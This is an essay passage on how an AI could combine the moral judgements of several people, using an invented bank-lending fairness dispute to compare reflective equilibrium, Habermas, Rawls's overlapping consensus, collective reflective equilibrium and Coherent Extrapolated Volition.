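The philosopher Catherine Elgin defines reflective equilibrium without mentioning a particular person. In a passage that Baumberger and Brun quote, she says an account is in equilibrium when its elements are reasonable in light of one another. The equilibrium is reflective when the whole account is as reasonable as any available alternative, given the relevant commitments people started with. Those commitments can belong to a community. In later work, Elgin borrows Kant's idea of a kingdom of ends to describe inquirers who jointly make the standards that bind them.

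She involves other people because their experiences differ, so a conviction they share has probably survived more challenges than one person's hunch. Baderin notes that Elgin has reservations about how much agreement adds. The lending case supports these reservations, since all three teachers found p, q and u attractive until they saw the formula. Although their working lives had been quite different, none had involved the relevant arithmetic.

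For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit tried reflecting with the public by presenting their provisional theory to interviewees and asking what was wrong with it. The theory included a list of capabilities, the things people need to be able to do or be to live well. Interviewees stressed that being able to communicate in the local language was important, and Wolff and de-Shalit added this to the list.

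According to Baderin, however, they more often fitted people's answers into categories they already had, for instance when interviewees talked about home or education. She thinks this happened because the task is difficult. Seeing how principles bear on cases takes philosophical skill, and it is hard to say how a group should decide what to believe when its judgements and principles conflict in many places at once. An AI could supply some of the skill, but it could also repeat the mistake. If Ana said that applicants deserve a hearing and the AI filed this under q, it would lose her point while appearing to include her.

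Some groups seem to manage a loose version of the method. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* draws on observations of research ethics committees in England's National Health Service and interviews with their members. It argues that reviewers tacitly use reflective equilibrium to reach balanced decisions, although no interviewee described their work that way. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* suggests that patients, parents, clinicians and insurers could use the method to build a shared argument about a medical technology. For example, some might support cochlear implants for deaf children by appealing to the child's open future and to theories about how hearing affects development. Both papers give some reason to think groups can reason this way, but a committee can reach a balanced decision about one study while its members' principles remain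 far apart.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a more demanding case for conversation in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). He argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. In such a discourse, anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim, introduce new ones and express their needs, and nobody may coerce anybody else. The participants must all be able to accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests if everyone followed the norm.

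Habermas objected that Rawls's theory lets one person work out the basic norms alone, by imagining a choice made in ignorance of their own place in society. He wanted people to actually discuss the norms, because someone thinking alone can only guess what others would say about their interests and how they would challenge each other. When people speak for themselves, others are less likely to misdescribe their interests. But people can also misunderstand their own interests, so others need to be able to challenge what they say.

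Even a long meeting between Ana, Ben and Chloe would fail this standard, because it wouldn't include the people the tool would turn away. Habermas's test also gives the bank no answer as long as anyone still reasonably disagrees. In his later political writings he treated a majority vote as a pause in a continuing argument, which would at least let the bank act.

### What a meeting might find

A discussion can also produce an option that nobody brought to it. Suppose Ana explains that she mainly worries about a machine refusing people without anyone hearing their case, and Chloe asks whether the tool has to refuse anyone. The bank could use it only to approve loans and send the other applicants to an officer.

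The bank could then choose the cut-offs that satisfy p and lower the first group's false positive rate to 13.3%, the same as the second group's. This removes the inequality that led Chloe to reject p. Out of 1,000 applicants in the first group, the tool would approve only 213 who would repay and 53 who would default. It would still miss far more of the repayers in that group than in the second, so q fails, but the repayers it misses would now get a hearing instead of a refusal.

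Formally, this is Ben's judgement set, since it accepts p and u and rejects q. Yet Ben may like it least, because it returns most decisions to officers whose hunches he distrusts and would make creditworthy people in the first group wait for a hearing much more often. Ana and Chloe might accept it for reasons that aren't in Ben's record.

An AI that worked with each teacher separately could have made the same proposal, but only if it had connected Ana's reason with Chloe's complaint before their sessions ended. An aggregation rule applied only to the three judgement sets would not have produced the proposal.

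### Pooling judgements without a meeting

Someone could agree that other people's judgements are evidence and still think a meeting is a poor way to collect it. They might prefer the pooled form of the joint procedure, in which the AI does the revising. A precedent is Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*.

Rawls begins with a class of competent judges. They have at least ordinary intelligence, know the relevant facts, reason with an open mind and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what each competing interest means to the person who has it. Rawls wants their agreement to count in favour of a principle, so he doesn't define them by their conclusions. If judges qualified by accepting the principle, using their agreement to support it would be circular.

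Rawls then collects their considered judgements about real conflicts of interest and looks for what he calls an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. The judges must have reached their verdicts without consciously applying such principles, or the test would again be circular. He expects individual quirks to cancel out when the explication covers many people and many cases.

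In this early version, a judgement counts as considered only if competent judges largely agree on it. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls discards all their verdicts on that type of case. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident in a judgement when competent people disagree about it.

This causes trouble in the lending case, where two of the three teachers accept each proposition. If two out of three is enough agreement, the pool contains p, q and u, which no consistent set of principles can accommodate. If it isn't enough, the pool contains no judgments on the questions the bank asked. Rawls also excludes hypothetical cases, so the AI couldn't use Hedden's coin case.

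O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls's reliance on consensus among competent judges, partly because some appeal to consensus is inescapable. The AI might therefore start with easy cases where the teachers agree, and then see which principles extend to the harder ones. The teachers might all agree, for example, that two applicants with identical files should get the same answer. But principles that fit the easy cases equally well may give different answers in the hard ones, as p and q do.

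Baderin keeps part of this early approach, since she prefers to take case judgements from the public. She points out that philosophers know which verdict helps which theory, and may have built careers on one of those theories. She compares the public to the independent coders scientists use to classify observations, because the coders don't know what result the experimenters want. Linguists similarly ask ordinary speakers whether a sentence sounds right, without expecting them to state the rules of grammar.

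Once Ana, Ben and Chloe have finished reflecting, they are in the philosopher's position, so if the AI thinks of a new pair of applicants, it should probably show it first to people who have never heard of p or q. Baderin would start from the majority's verdict and give it less weight where the public is more divided. If opinion followed income, she would check whether people were judging in their own interest. She answers the objection that untrained people judge carelessly by saying that researchers can give participants the facts, control the conditions and screen out those who don't meet the standard, which is harder for philosophers to do to themselves.

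She pools only the judgements. She still thinks the revising makes sense only as one person's reasoning, so her proposal supports a joint equilibrium less than its public element might suggest.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in bioethics

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, develop a collective procedure for making policy. They begin with data on public attitudes and screen it for framing effects, misunderstandings and unrepresentative samples. Where possible, they also compare what people say with how people act. Citizens' juries can then discuss the issue. Finally, a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and lay members looks for coherence between the screened attitudes and a range of ethical theories and principles.

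The policymakers give a public preference more weight when more of the serious ethical theories support it. If it conflicts with most reasonable theories, they set it aside, however popular it is. They don't try to settle which theory is right, and unlike someone seeking an individual equilibrium, they don't consult their own intuitions.

Savulescu and colleagues apply this approach to the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million responses on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred to save more lives. Utilitarianism supports this preference, and so does a simplified version of Rawls's contractualism, in which we choose a rule without knowing who we will be in the crash. People also preferred to save women over men, which conflicts with both theories and with the rules of a German government commission, which forbid distinctions based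 on personal features.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) adds a survey about two lifeboats, one carrying one person and the other five. Of the 109 respondents, 107 would save the five. Only 2 would toss a coin to decide which boat to rescue, although the philosopher John Taurek argued that this treats everyone equally.

The method is less persuasive when the theories disagree. In another survey, the public preferred to save a younger patient even when both patients would live equally long afterwards. Utilitarianism doesn't justify this preference, so Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because they have had less of a good life. That may be right, but if policymakers can keep adding theories, they will eventually find support for most preferences. The AI could guard against this by choosing all its theories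 before it sees the survey.

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. Savulescu also says it isn't exactly clear how to decide whether to revise the intuition or the theory. The bank is in a similar position, since p and q are both attractive and supported by serious arguments.

Singapore is now funding a larger trial of the approach. *CREPSING*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a five-year grant of about $3.9 million that runs until October 2029. The researchers plan to write policies that reflect local values, working with the leaders of genomics programmes, one of which aims to recruit a million Singaporeans. Bauer's *Job* (2026), a recruitment notice for the related national programme CREST-SG, lists artificial intelligence as one of the programme's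 four fields, alongside healthy longevity, precision medicine and pandemics.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

An AI could also try to work out where a joint reflection would lead without holding one. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this for a superintelligent AI and all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the proposal Goertzel was responding to. Yudkowsky imagines what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

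The last condition requires the AI to try to predict how people would influence one another, rather than the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Yudkowsky argues that this makes the prediction more realistic, because people do interact, and that some of what makes people kinder comes from their social lives. But he allows the process to leave out social influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

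He describes the predictions with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable or random someone's extrapolated wishes are. If Ben might end up either keeping or dropping p, depending on chance events, his view of p has a large spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't.
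- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

Coherence is then strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement against them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent it. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that these rules of influence belonged in the AI's starting instructions, because they might make the instructions too hard to improve.

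In Yudkowsky's answers, the AI extrapolates people both individually and in interaction. When asked how the extrapolation works, he describes a detailed model of each individual mind, and imagines giving you new knowledge and having you think for a year. Elsewhere he says he is picturing individual minds "and their social interaction". Coherence is a relation between individual volitions. So the proposal is a joint procedure followed by something like an aggregation rule, in which people remain separate but develop together, and the AI combines their wishes at the end.

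The social part is easy to leave out. The opening summary of Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes people who know what the AI knows, consider all the arguments and understand themselves better, but it doesn't mention growing up together. An AI that followed only that summary could extrapolate Ana, Ben and Chloe separately.

Yudkowsky also considers giving each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejects this as a starting point. If people collectively wanted a system of individual wishes, a collective process could create one. But a system that began with individual wishes would have no way to revise its rules about who counts as an individual or how their wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time.

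In the lending case, two of the three teachers accept u but want different cut-offs, and Ana is firmly opposed. A process with a cautious standard for approval would probably leave the matter open. Arbital similarly recommends that the AI leave alone questions on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings. But caution about acting isn't neutral between the teachers, because if the bank leaves the tool unused, its officers go on deciding as before, which is what Ana wanted.

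### Whose conclusion is it?

The main objection to this kind of joint reflection is that the result may depend more on the social process the AI simulates than on the people in it. The AI has to decide who meets whom, what they talk about and which influences to leave out. The simulated Ana may come to accept u if she spends her first year with Ben, but may not if she spends it with the people his cooperative turned down. Yudkowsky himself says that the AI's answer may not match any individual's best decision, or even "the best vote of any real, actual adult humankind".

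His notion of spread is a partial reply. The AI could run the simulated discussion many times, changing who speaks first and which cases come up, and rely only on conclusions that survive these changes. If Ana's view of u depends on whether Ben speaks before Chloe, it has a large spread and the AI shouldn't rely on it. However, this can't detect an error that all the simulations share. If the AI's model of Ana is more agreeable than Ana is, the simulated Ana will give way in every run.

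Defenders can add that separate reflection involves a social process too. Ana's views came from her upbringing and her clients, and the AI still chooses the cases she sees in a private session. The padded cell is also an imagined setting, and an odd one to prefer. This is fair, but it only shows that both procedures have the problem.

A better reply is to ask the people themselves. In his 1951 procedure, Rawls tests a principle by checking whether competent judges come to accept it after they have discussed it openly and each has "thought it over" and compared it with their own considered judgements. The AI could do the same with its three teachers. They would talk, or the AI would combine their views into a joint proposal, and then each teacher would consider the result alone. If Ana rejects it a week later, with nobody waiting for her to agree, the AI shouldn't describe it as her view.

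This check is much harder to apply to Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Yudkowsky suspects that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning. He suggests that one person, the Last Judge, might look at the outcome and approve or reject it, but he leaves open whether even this is necessary. An AI with a few living teachers has no such reason to skip the check. It can also ask Ana which parts of the proposal she rejects, and whether she could accept the rest for reasons of her own.

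## Third view: seek agreement only on shared principles

If Ana rejects most of a joint proposal but can accept part of it for her own reasons, the AI could settle for that part. Rawls took a similar position about whole societies in his later work. He no longer expected citizens to share a moral outlook, so he looked for political principles that each could support from their own outlook. He called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

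### Why Rawls asked for less

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, began with what he called the fact of pluralism. People in a free society hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral views, and he thought free institutions would sustain this disagreement. He called an outlook that covers much of life a comprehensive doctrine, and thought a state could get everyone to live by the same one only by oppressing people. This applies to secular philosophies as much as to religions. Kant's ideal of autonomy and John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality concern far more than politics, and many citizens don't share them, so neither can be everyone's basis for judging whether institutions are just.

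His alternative was a political conception of justice, a set of principles for a society's main institutions that doesn't presuppose any comprehensive doctrine. It builds on ideas already familiar in a democracy's public life, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. A Catholic and a utilitarian could then accept the same principles about religious freedom while disagreeing about almost all the underlying religious and moral questions.

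Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, which is a compromise between interests. Hobbes, for example, tried to justify obedience to a ruler by appealing only to people's fear of death and their desire for a comfortable life. An agreement on that basis lasts only as long as it suits the parties, so it may collapse when the balance of power shifts. In an overlapping consensus, people think the principles are right, so they have a reason to keep to them even when they could get away with breaking them.

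Suppose Ben agrees to let rejected applicants appeal because Ana has friends at the regulator. He would stop supporting appeals if her friends retired. But if he supports appeals because his cooperative's files were full of mistakes, his support doesn't depend on whom Ana knows. The AI could ask each teacher whether they would still want the rule if they got their way on everything else, though people who are bargaining may not answer honestly.

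### Shared principles, separate foundations

Rawls still wanted reflective equilibrium to be wide, but he also wanted it to be general, meaning that everyone affirms the same political conception. He calls reflective equilibrium "full" when it is both wide and general. People in full reflective equilibrium can still disagree about God and about how to live.

He explained how this works in a reply to Habermas, using three kinds of justification. Besch quotes the main passages in *Patterns of Justification*. Pro tanto justification, meaning justification as far as it goes, uses political values alone. It consists of showing that a conception orders these values well enough to give reasonable answers to all or nearly all questions about the constitution and basic justice. A citizen's other values might still outweigh the political ones, so in full justification each citizen fits the conception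 into their own comprehensive doctrine, as either true or reasonable. Public justification happens when all reasonable citizens have done this and take into account that the others have too.

So Rawls uses both procedures the AI was choosing between. The argument from political values draws only on shared material, as in a joint procedure. Each citizen then separately fits the principles into their own doctrine, and nobody else needs to inspect how they do it. Citizens give weight to the fact that others accept the principles, but the contents of other people's doctrines "have no normative role in public justification". An AI could copy this by drafting a rule from grounds the teachers share and taking it to each of them separately. It would then tell each teacher that the others had accepted the rule, without giving their reasons.

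The shared part of the argument relies on public reason, which is reasoning about common rules from grounds that everyone bound by them can accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) ties it to a criterion of reciprocity. Anyone who proposes terms must believe that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably agree to them without being dominated or manipulated. Understanding the reasoning isn't enough. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him burned, but he could not reasonably be expected to agree to it.

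Rawls applied public reason only to fundamental political questions, and mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office. He exempted discussions in churches, universities and other associations. A bank's lending rules are at best a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes a broader ideal, under which we should support only those moral or political rules that we can justify to the people we would impose them on. This ideal seems to apply to the bank's rules, because the bank imposes them on applicants.

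Besch finds a tension in Rawls's account. If a conception has to fit into each citizen's doctrine, it seems the doctrines should affect which conception we choose. Rawls denies this, because a conception designed to suit particular doctrines would rest on grounds that other people reject. Besch describes a strict reading, on which the doctrines have no influence, and a relaxed one, on which they can help to choose between conceptions that are each defensible on shared grounds. For instance, the AI might have equally good public arguments for written and in-person appeals, and know that Ana's outlook favours in-person appeals. On the relaxed reading, it could choose in-person appeals for that reason, provided Ben and Chloe agree this is a fair way to decide.

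### Would such a consensus form?

Rawls argued that an overlapping consensus was possible but didn't try to show that it was likely. A computer simulation gives a first idea of when one might be likely. It uses a formal model of reflective equilibrium in which simulated citizens adjust their judgements and principles one sentence at a time.

Each citizen considers 17 sentences and their negations. Four of the sentences are comprehensive doctrines, 12 are everyday moral judgements and one is a political conception. Each doctrine implies, contradicts or leaves open each everyday judgement, with each of the three equally likely. The citizen starts with a random set of everyday judgements and no opinion about the doctrines or the conception.

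The simulation mainly varies how the doctrines bear on the conception. A doctrine can imply the conception, contradict it or have no connection to it. In two stranger cases, the conception implies the doctrine, or rejecting the doctrine commits the citizen to the conception. Five kinds of link and four doctrines make 70 combinations, if we ignore which doctrine has which link. Each combination had 1,000 runs, for 70,000 in all.

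Citizens ended up accepting the conception in 34.7% of the runs. The rate was 33.5% when none of the four doctrines implied it and 74.5% when all four did. When none of the doctrines had any connection to the conception, no citizen accepted it.

The 33.5% is surprisingly high for a conception that no doctrine implies. It presumably comes almost entirely from the last kind of link. In 885 runs out of 1,000, on average, citizens rejected more doctrines than they accepted, and with such links, each rejection gave them a reason to accept the conception. But the designer of the simulation couldn't think of a real doctrine and a real conception related in this way. If we set these links aside, doctrines that are merely neutral toward the conception don't help it, and only those that imply it do, as Rawls had assumed.

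Even the 74.5% is only the chance that a single citizen accepts the conception. If three citizens' results were independent, all three would accept it about 41% of the time. Their results may well be correlated, since citizens of the same society face the same arguments, but the chance that all three accept it would still usually be lower than 74.5%.

The simulation also offers only one political conception, while real societies argue about several, which would probably make agreement harder. In other ways it may be too pessimistic. The citizens start without political judgements and have no shared political culture, so they have no reason to accept a conception without links to any doctrine, which more or less guarantees the result of zero. Someone with firm convictions about fair trials might accept a conception that made sense of those convictions, even if their religion had no bearing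 on the subject. The designer suggests adding political judgements of this kind next.

Ana, Ben and Chloe do have convictions about how a bank should treat people, so the AI could look for a rule that each of them has some reason to support. If a teacher merely doesn't object to a rule, the AI could treat that as a warning.

### A rule the three teachers could share

One candidate is the following rule, which we can call r. Whenever the bank refuses a loan, whether by a tool or an officer's decision, it must give the applicant the main reasons, let them correct mistakes, and let them appeal to a person who can overturn the refusal. It must also publish, for each group, the share of approved borrowers who repay and its best estimates of both error rates. (They have to be estimates, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

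Suppose Ana supports r because her religion teaches that nobody should be condemned unheard. Ben judges rules by their results. He expects appeals to catch errors in the files, and he likes making officers write down reasons that he can later compare with what borrowers did. Chloe thinks the bank owes people an explanation whether or not they would repay, and she wants the public to see the inequality in error rates. The AI can defend r without mentioning any of these outlooks, by pointing out that files contain mistakes and that people should be able to challenge decisions that affect them this much.

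Nobody has to give up a judgement to accept r, because r is logically independent of p, q and u. Ana can add r to her judgements and still reject the tool, and Ben and Chloe can add it to theirs and still accept the tool. Unlike any of the original propositions, r therefore has unanimous support.

However, r does almost nothing to resolve the original dispute. In the setting that satisfies p, the tool refuses 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the first group and 600 of the 1,000 in the second, of whom 120 and 80 respectively would have repaid. If appeals work perfectly, all 200 of these people get loans and no other rejected applicant does. The share of approved borrowers who repay then rises from 80% to 83.3% in both groups, and nobody who would repay goes without a loan. But 30% of those who would default in the first group still have loans, compared with 13.3% in the second, and no appeal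 against a refusal can change that. The bank's final decisions therefore still satisfy p and violate q.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that incompatible measures of fairness represent the different ways in which people and social groups understand fairness, so an AI system for a mixed society needs more than one. This is a good reason for the bank to keep reporting what p and q each measure, but the bank still has to choose a cut-off, and r doesn't settle which one.

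### Must people share their reasons?

Rawls lets people support the same principles for different private reasons, but he also wants an argument for those principles that they can all accept. He allows citizens to bring their religion into political debate on fundamental matters if they supply public reasons in due course. Other philosophers think this shared argument is unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who hold that public justifications consist of shared or accessible reasons, from convergence theorists, who allow reasons that people don't share.

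Gerald Gaus was the most influential convergence theorist. In his account, each person ranks the proposed rules, along with the option of having no rule on the matter, by their own standards. A rule is eligible if everyone prefers it to no rule. On this view, Ana's religion can help justify r directly, even though it means nothing to Ben, and the AI doesn't need to find an argument that works for both of them.

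*Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* defends convergence because it shows more respect for pluralism and individual liberty. If only shared reasons count, communities of faith are at a disadvantage, since many of their members' most important reasons are excluded. The paper adds that this restriction could threaten religious exemptions.

The same feature makes rules easier to block. If Ana's religion gives her a sufficient reason to reject the tool, then under convergence that reason can defeat any rule allowing the tool. Her power to block a rule depends on what would happen without one. If officers would go on deciding as before, Ana prefers that to the tool, so no rule permitting the tool is eligible. If the bank would install the tool anyway with no safeguards, she may prefer a rule that regulates it. An AI that used Gaus's test would have to specify which alternative it was comparing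 rules against, and the teachers could reasonably disagree about that too.

Tyndal takes a position in between. Unlike the philosopher Jonathan Quong, he rejects the requirement that only public reasons may count, but he argues that people still need some shared standards for evaluating reasons. For example, if Ben claims that appeals catch errors, Ana and Chloe should be able to agree on what would show that he was right, even if none of the three supports appeals for that reason alone.

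Convergence is practical for the AI because the AI can work from the teachers' separate records. Agreements reached this way may also survive the loss of one argument better than agreements that depend on a single shared argument. If the files turned out to contain hardly any mistakes, Ana would still want hearings. But Ben might leave the agreement, and the others would have no shared argument to persuade him to stay. The best case for r therefore includes both the shared argument and each teacher's own reasons. When the AI can't find a shared argument, convergence seems good enough for a rule that the teachers can easily revise.

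### Extending the idea to AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel has used Rawls's approach to ask which values AI should follow. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everybody by evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who disagreed. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles while people still disagree, and the first option he considers is an overlapping consensus.

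Human rights are his most promising example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have proved a good way to reduce harm. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain arguments for them. But the rights with the widest support are mostly protections against harm, which rule out some actions without telling an AI what to aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but they have less support. In the lending case, too, everyone supports r, but r leaves the main question open.

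Gabriel also considers the many ethics codes for AI. A review of 84 documents found that they were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. The largest share came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it might be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. He thinks such a consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they have seen the principles in practice.

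The second option Gabriel considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. It doesn't settle the lending case either. Someone behind the veil would know only that they are one of the 2,000 applicants in the example. The setting that satisfies p approves 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second. The setting that satisfies q, with both error rates at 20%, approves 560 and 440. Both settings approve 1,000 people in total, 800 of whom will repay, so this person's chances are the same either way.

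Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism by assuming this sort of equal chance of being anyone. If only loans and repayments matter, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either setting. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off group, as Rawls would, may prefer setting q because it gives the second group 40 more loans. But all 40 go to people who will default. If such loans do the borrowers more harm than good, the second group is better off with setting p.

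Neuman asks whether a language model could take the place of the person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls tried to make people impartial by removing what they know about their identity. A model might come close to impartiality in the opposite way, because its training text describes the world from many social positions and it occupies none of them. Neuman cautions that an answer that sounds impartial might only average the training text, reproduce the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or reflect later training that rewards talk of fairness and inclusion. To tell these apart, Neuman suggests comparing models before and after that later training, and replacing real groups with invented ones called Orins, Belans and Taves. The paper reports no results from these tests.

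A more immediate danger for the bank is what Neuman calls alignment-induced consensus. Models that have learned to acknowledge every perspective may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". If the AI asked itself what all three teachers could accept, it might propose that the bank treat every applicant fairly and transparently. Everyone would agree to that, but it wouldn't constrain the bank. By contrast, r would cost the bank money. The tool refuses 1,000 people in the example, so if half of them appealed, the bank would have to pay for 500 reviews. When the AI drafts a shared principle, it should be able to name something the principle forbids and someone who would want it allowed.

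Neuman also insists that a government can't fulfil its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. Similarly, the AI could use a model to predict what rejected applicants might dislike about r, but the bank should still ask some of them.

### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls seeks agreement only from reasonable citizens, who are prepared to offer one another fair terms and to keep to them, even when this is against their own interests, as long as others do the same. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all count as reasonable. A teacher who wanted the bank to refuse everyone in the second group because he disliked them would not, since he could hardly think it reasonable for that group to accept his rule.

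Rawls, however, builds more into the word "reasonable". As *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes, a doctrine counts as reasonable only if it does "not reject the essentials of a democratic regime". Besch argues that Rawls's reasonable citizens must also be able to accept the main values of his political liberalism, or at least not be committed to rejecting them. People who think carefully and behave well may still not qualify. To that extent, the definition guarantees a consensus among the reasonable. An AI could exclude Ana in the same way by counting only teachers who accept that banks may automate decisions, and u would then become unanimous.

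Rawls could answer that any agreement on fair terms has to exclude people who reject fair terms. He also treats following public reason as a moral duty, not a legal one, so nobody loses their freedom of speech. But that freedom wouldn't help Ana much if the AI stopped listening to her. A better safeguard is to set the test before the teachers give their verdicts and base it on how they treat one another's claims. Rawls took a similar precaution in 1951 when he refused to define competent judges by their conclusions.

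Larger groups increase the temptation to narrow the definition of "reasonable". On Besch's reading, a principle fails if some actual reasonable citizens reasonably disagree with it, which gives each of them something close to a veto. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of accepting r, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 1 in 23,000. An AI with so many teachers would have to either accept less than unanimity, which is the more honest option, or decide that the last few objectors were unreasonable.

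### Does public reason settle enough?

Setting comprehensive doctrines aside helps when they are the source of the dispute, but in the lending case they mostly aren't. People of any religion or none can assess the formula, the coin example and Hellman's distinction between belief and action. Ana, Ben and Chloe have been using something close to public reason from the start, and they still disagree about p, q and u.

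Rawls expected such disagreements. He thought public reason contained a family of political conceptions, which could share the same values but rank them differently. He held that the majority's decision is legitimate and binding when officials follow public reason and citizens judge the issue as if they were legislators following it too. Those who lose the vote may think another decision more reasonable, but they can accept that the others voted reasonably.

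The three teachers can't simply do this. If they vote on complete positions, each position gets one vote. If they vote on the propositions separately, they accept all three and contradict themselves as a group. They would need to state second choices or let someone else decide. The AI could report that they all support r, that each considers the others' positions reasonable, and that the bank's board must choose among those positions. This is less than the bank asked for, but the board would know which part of the decision the teachers had agreed on.

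### How far should the AI dig?

Baderin doubts that reflective equilibrium suits this kind of agreement at all. She argues that legitimate political decisions often depend on obscuring deeper divisions, and that reflective equilibrium is a searching process that exposes them. She refers to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, neighbours may all want a lower speed limit, though one is worried about children and another about noise.

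Ana and Ben both supported the appeal, but one more question can divide them. Suppose the AI asks what should happen under r when the tool and the reviewer disagree. Ana says the reviewer must have the last word, because a hearing must be able to change the outcome. Ben says the reviewer should overrule the tool only if the applicant has shown that a fact in the file is wrong, because otherwise reviewers will go back to relying on hunches.

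If the AI had left the question alone, a manager would have had to answer it, perhaps without realising that the teachers disagreed, because the bank must know before the first appeal what a reviewer may do. No appeal depends on whether Ana's religion is true, or on whether Ben is right to judge rules by their results, so those questions can wait indefinitely. Baderin's objection is strong against an AI that tries to make the teachers' whole outlooks agree, but weaker against one that asks only the questions the bank needs answered to apply the rule. The AI won't always be able to tell beforehand which questions those are.

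Leaving a disagreement unresolved is also different from hiding it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on the later Rawls, among others, to argue that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation. It also argues that users should be able to tell whether an AI system revised its view for a reason or to appease them. The AI could apply the same standard to its teachers. If Ben eventually agrees to give reviewers the last word, the record should show whether an argument changed his mind or he gave way so that everyone could finish.

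## Does separate reflection bring people closer?

If careful reflection led everyone to the same view, it would hardly matter whether the AI worked with its teachers separately or together. Ana, Ben and Chloe reached different views, but they are only three invented people. Philosophers' computer simulations with thousands of starting points suggest that separate reflection can bring people somewhat closer, but not close enough to make the choice of procedure unimportant.

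### Two kinds of convergence

In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two kinds of convergence. Intrapersonal convergence means that one person's reflection, from a given starting point, has only one possible end point, while interpersonal convergence means that several people's reflection ends at the same point. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if one person could reach either of two end points, two people who both started where that person did could reach different ones.

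Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person's own reflection converges, but denied that different people's reflection converges on the same views. People start with different considered judgements, and some of the differences may survive even if everyone follows the method perfectly. They suggested that a good method should lead rational people who follow it flawlessly to converge over time. If reflective equilibrium doesn't do this, it looks too weak to justify anyone's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives an extreme version of one of their worries, that someone calm, well informed and disinterested could still hold, as a considered judgement, that killing at random is morally required.

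Their remedy was to start only from judgements that the person is justified in holding. Most defenders of the method reject this because they think reflection should determine which judgements are justified. An AI that adopted the remedy would have to decide whether Chloe's judgement about the two defaulters was justified before she had examined it.

Scanlon instead denies that following the method conscientiously is enough to justify someone's conclusions. When we meet someone who has reached a different equilibrium, he thinks we should find out why we differ. We may have started with different judgements, adjusted them differently or considered different principles. If we find a mistake, one of us should revise. If we find none, we may have to accept that two conflicting views are equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism rather than relativism. A philosopher can reasonably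 accept that, but the bank needs one set of cut-offs, so it matters how often the method would leave it with several answers.

### A model of one person's reflection

For decades this debate relied on what seemed plausible, since nobody had described the method precisely enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a set of rules that a computer can follow. (The simulation of Rawls's overlapping consensus used the same model.)

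In the model, a topic is a list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and they can have no view on others. The commitments can conflict in ways the person hasn't noticed, but never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as its principles.

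Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Account (A) measures how well the theory fits the commitments, systematicity (S) measures how much the theory implies with how few principles, and faithfulness (F) measures how much of the person's starting view survives:

A = 1 − (a/n)²

S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

F = 1 − (f/n)²

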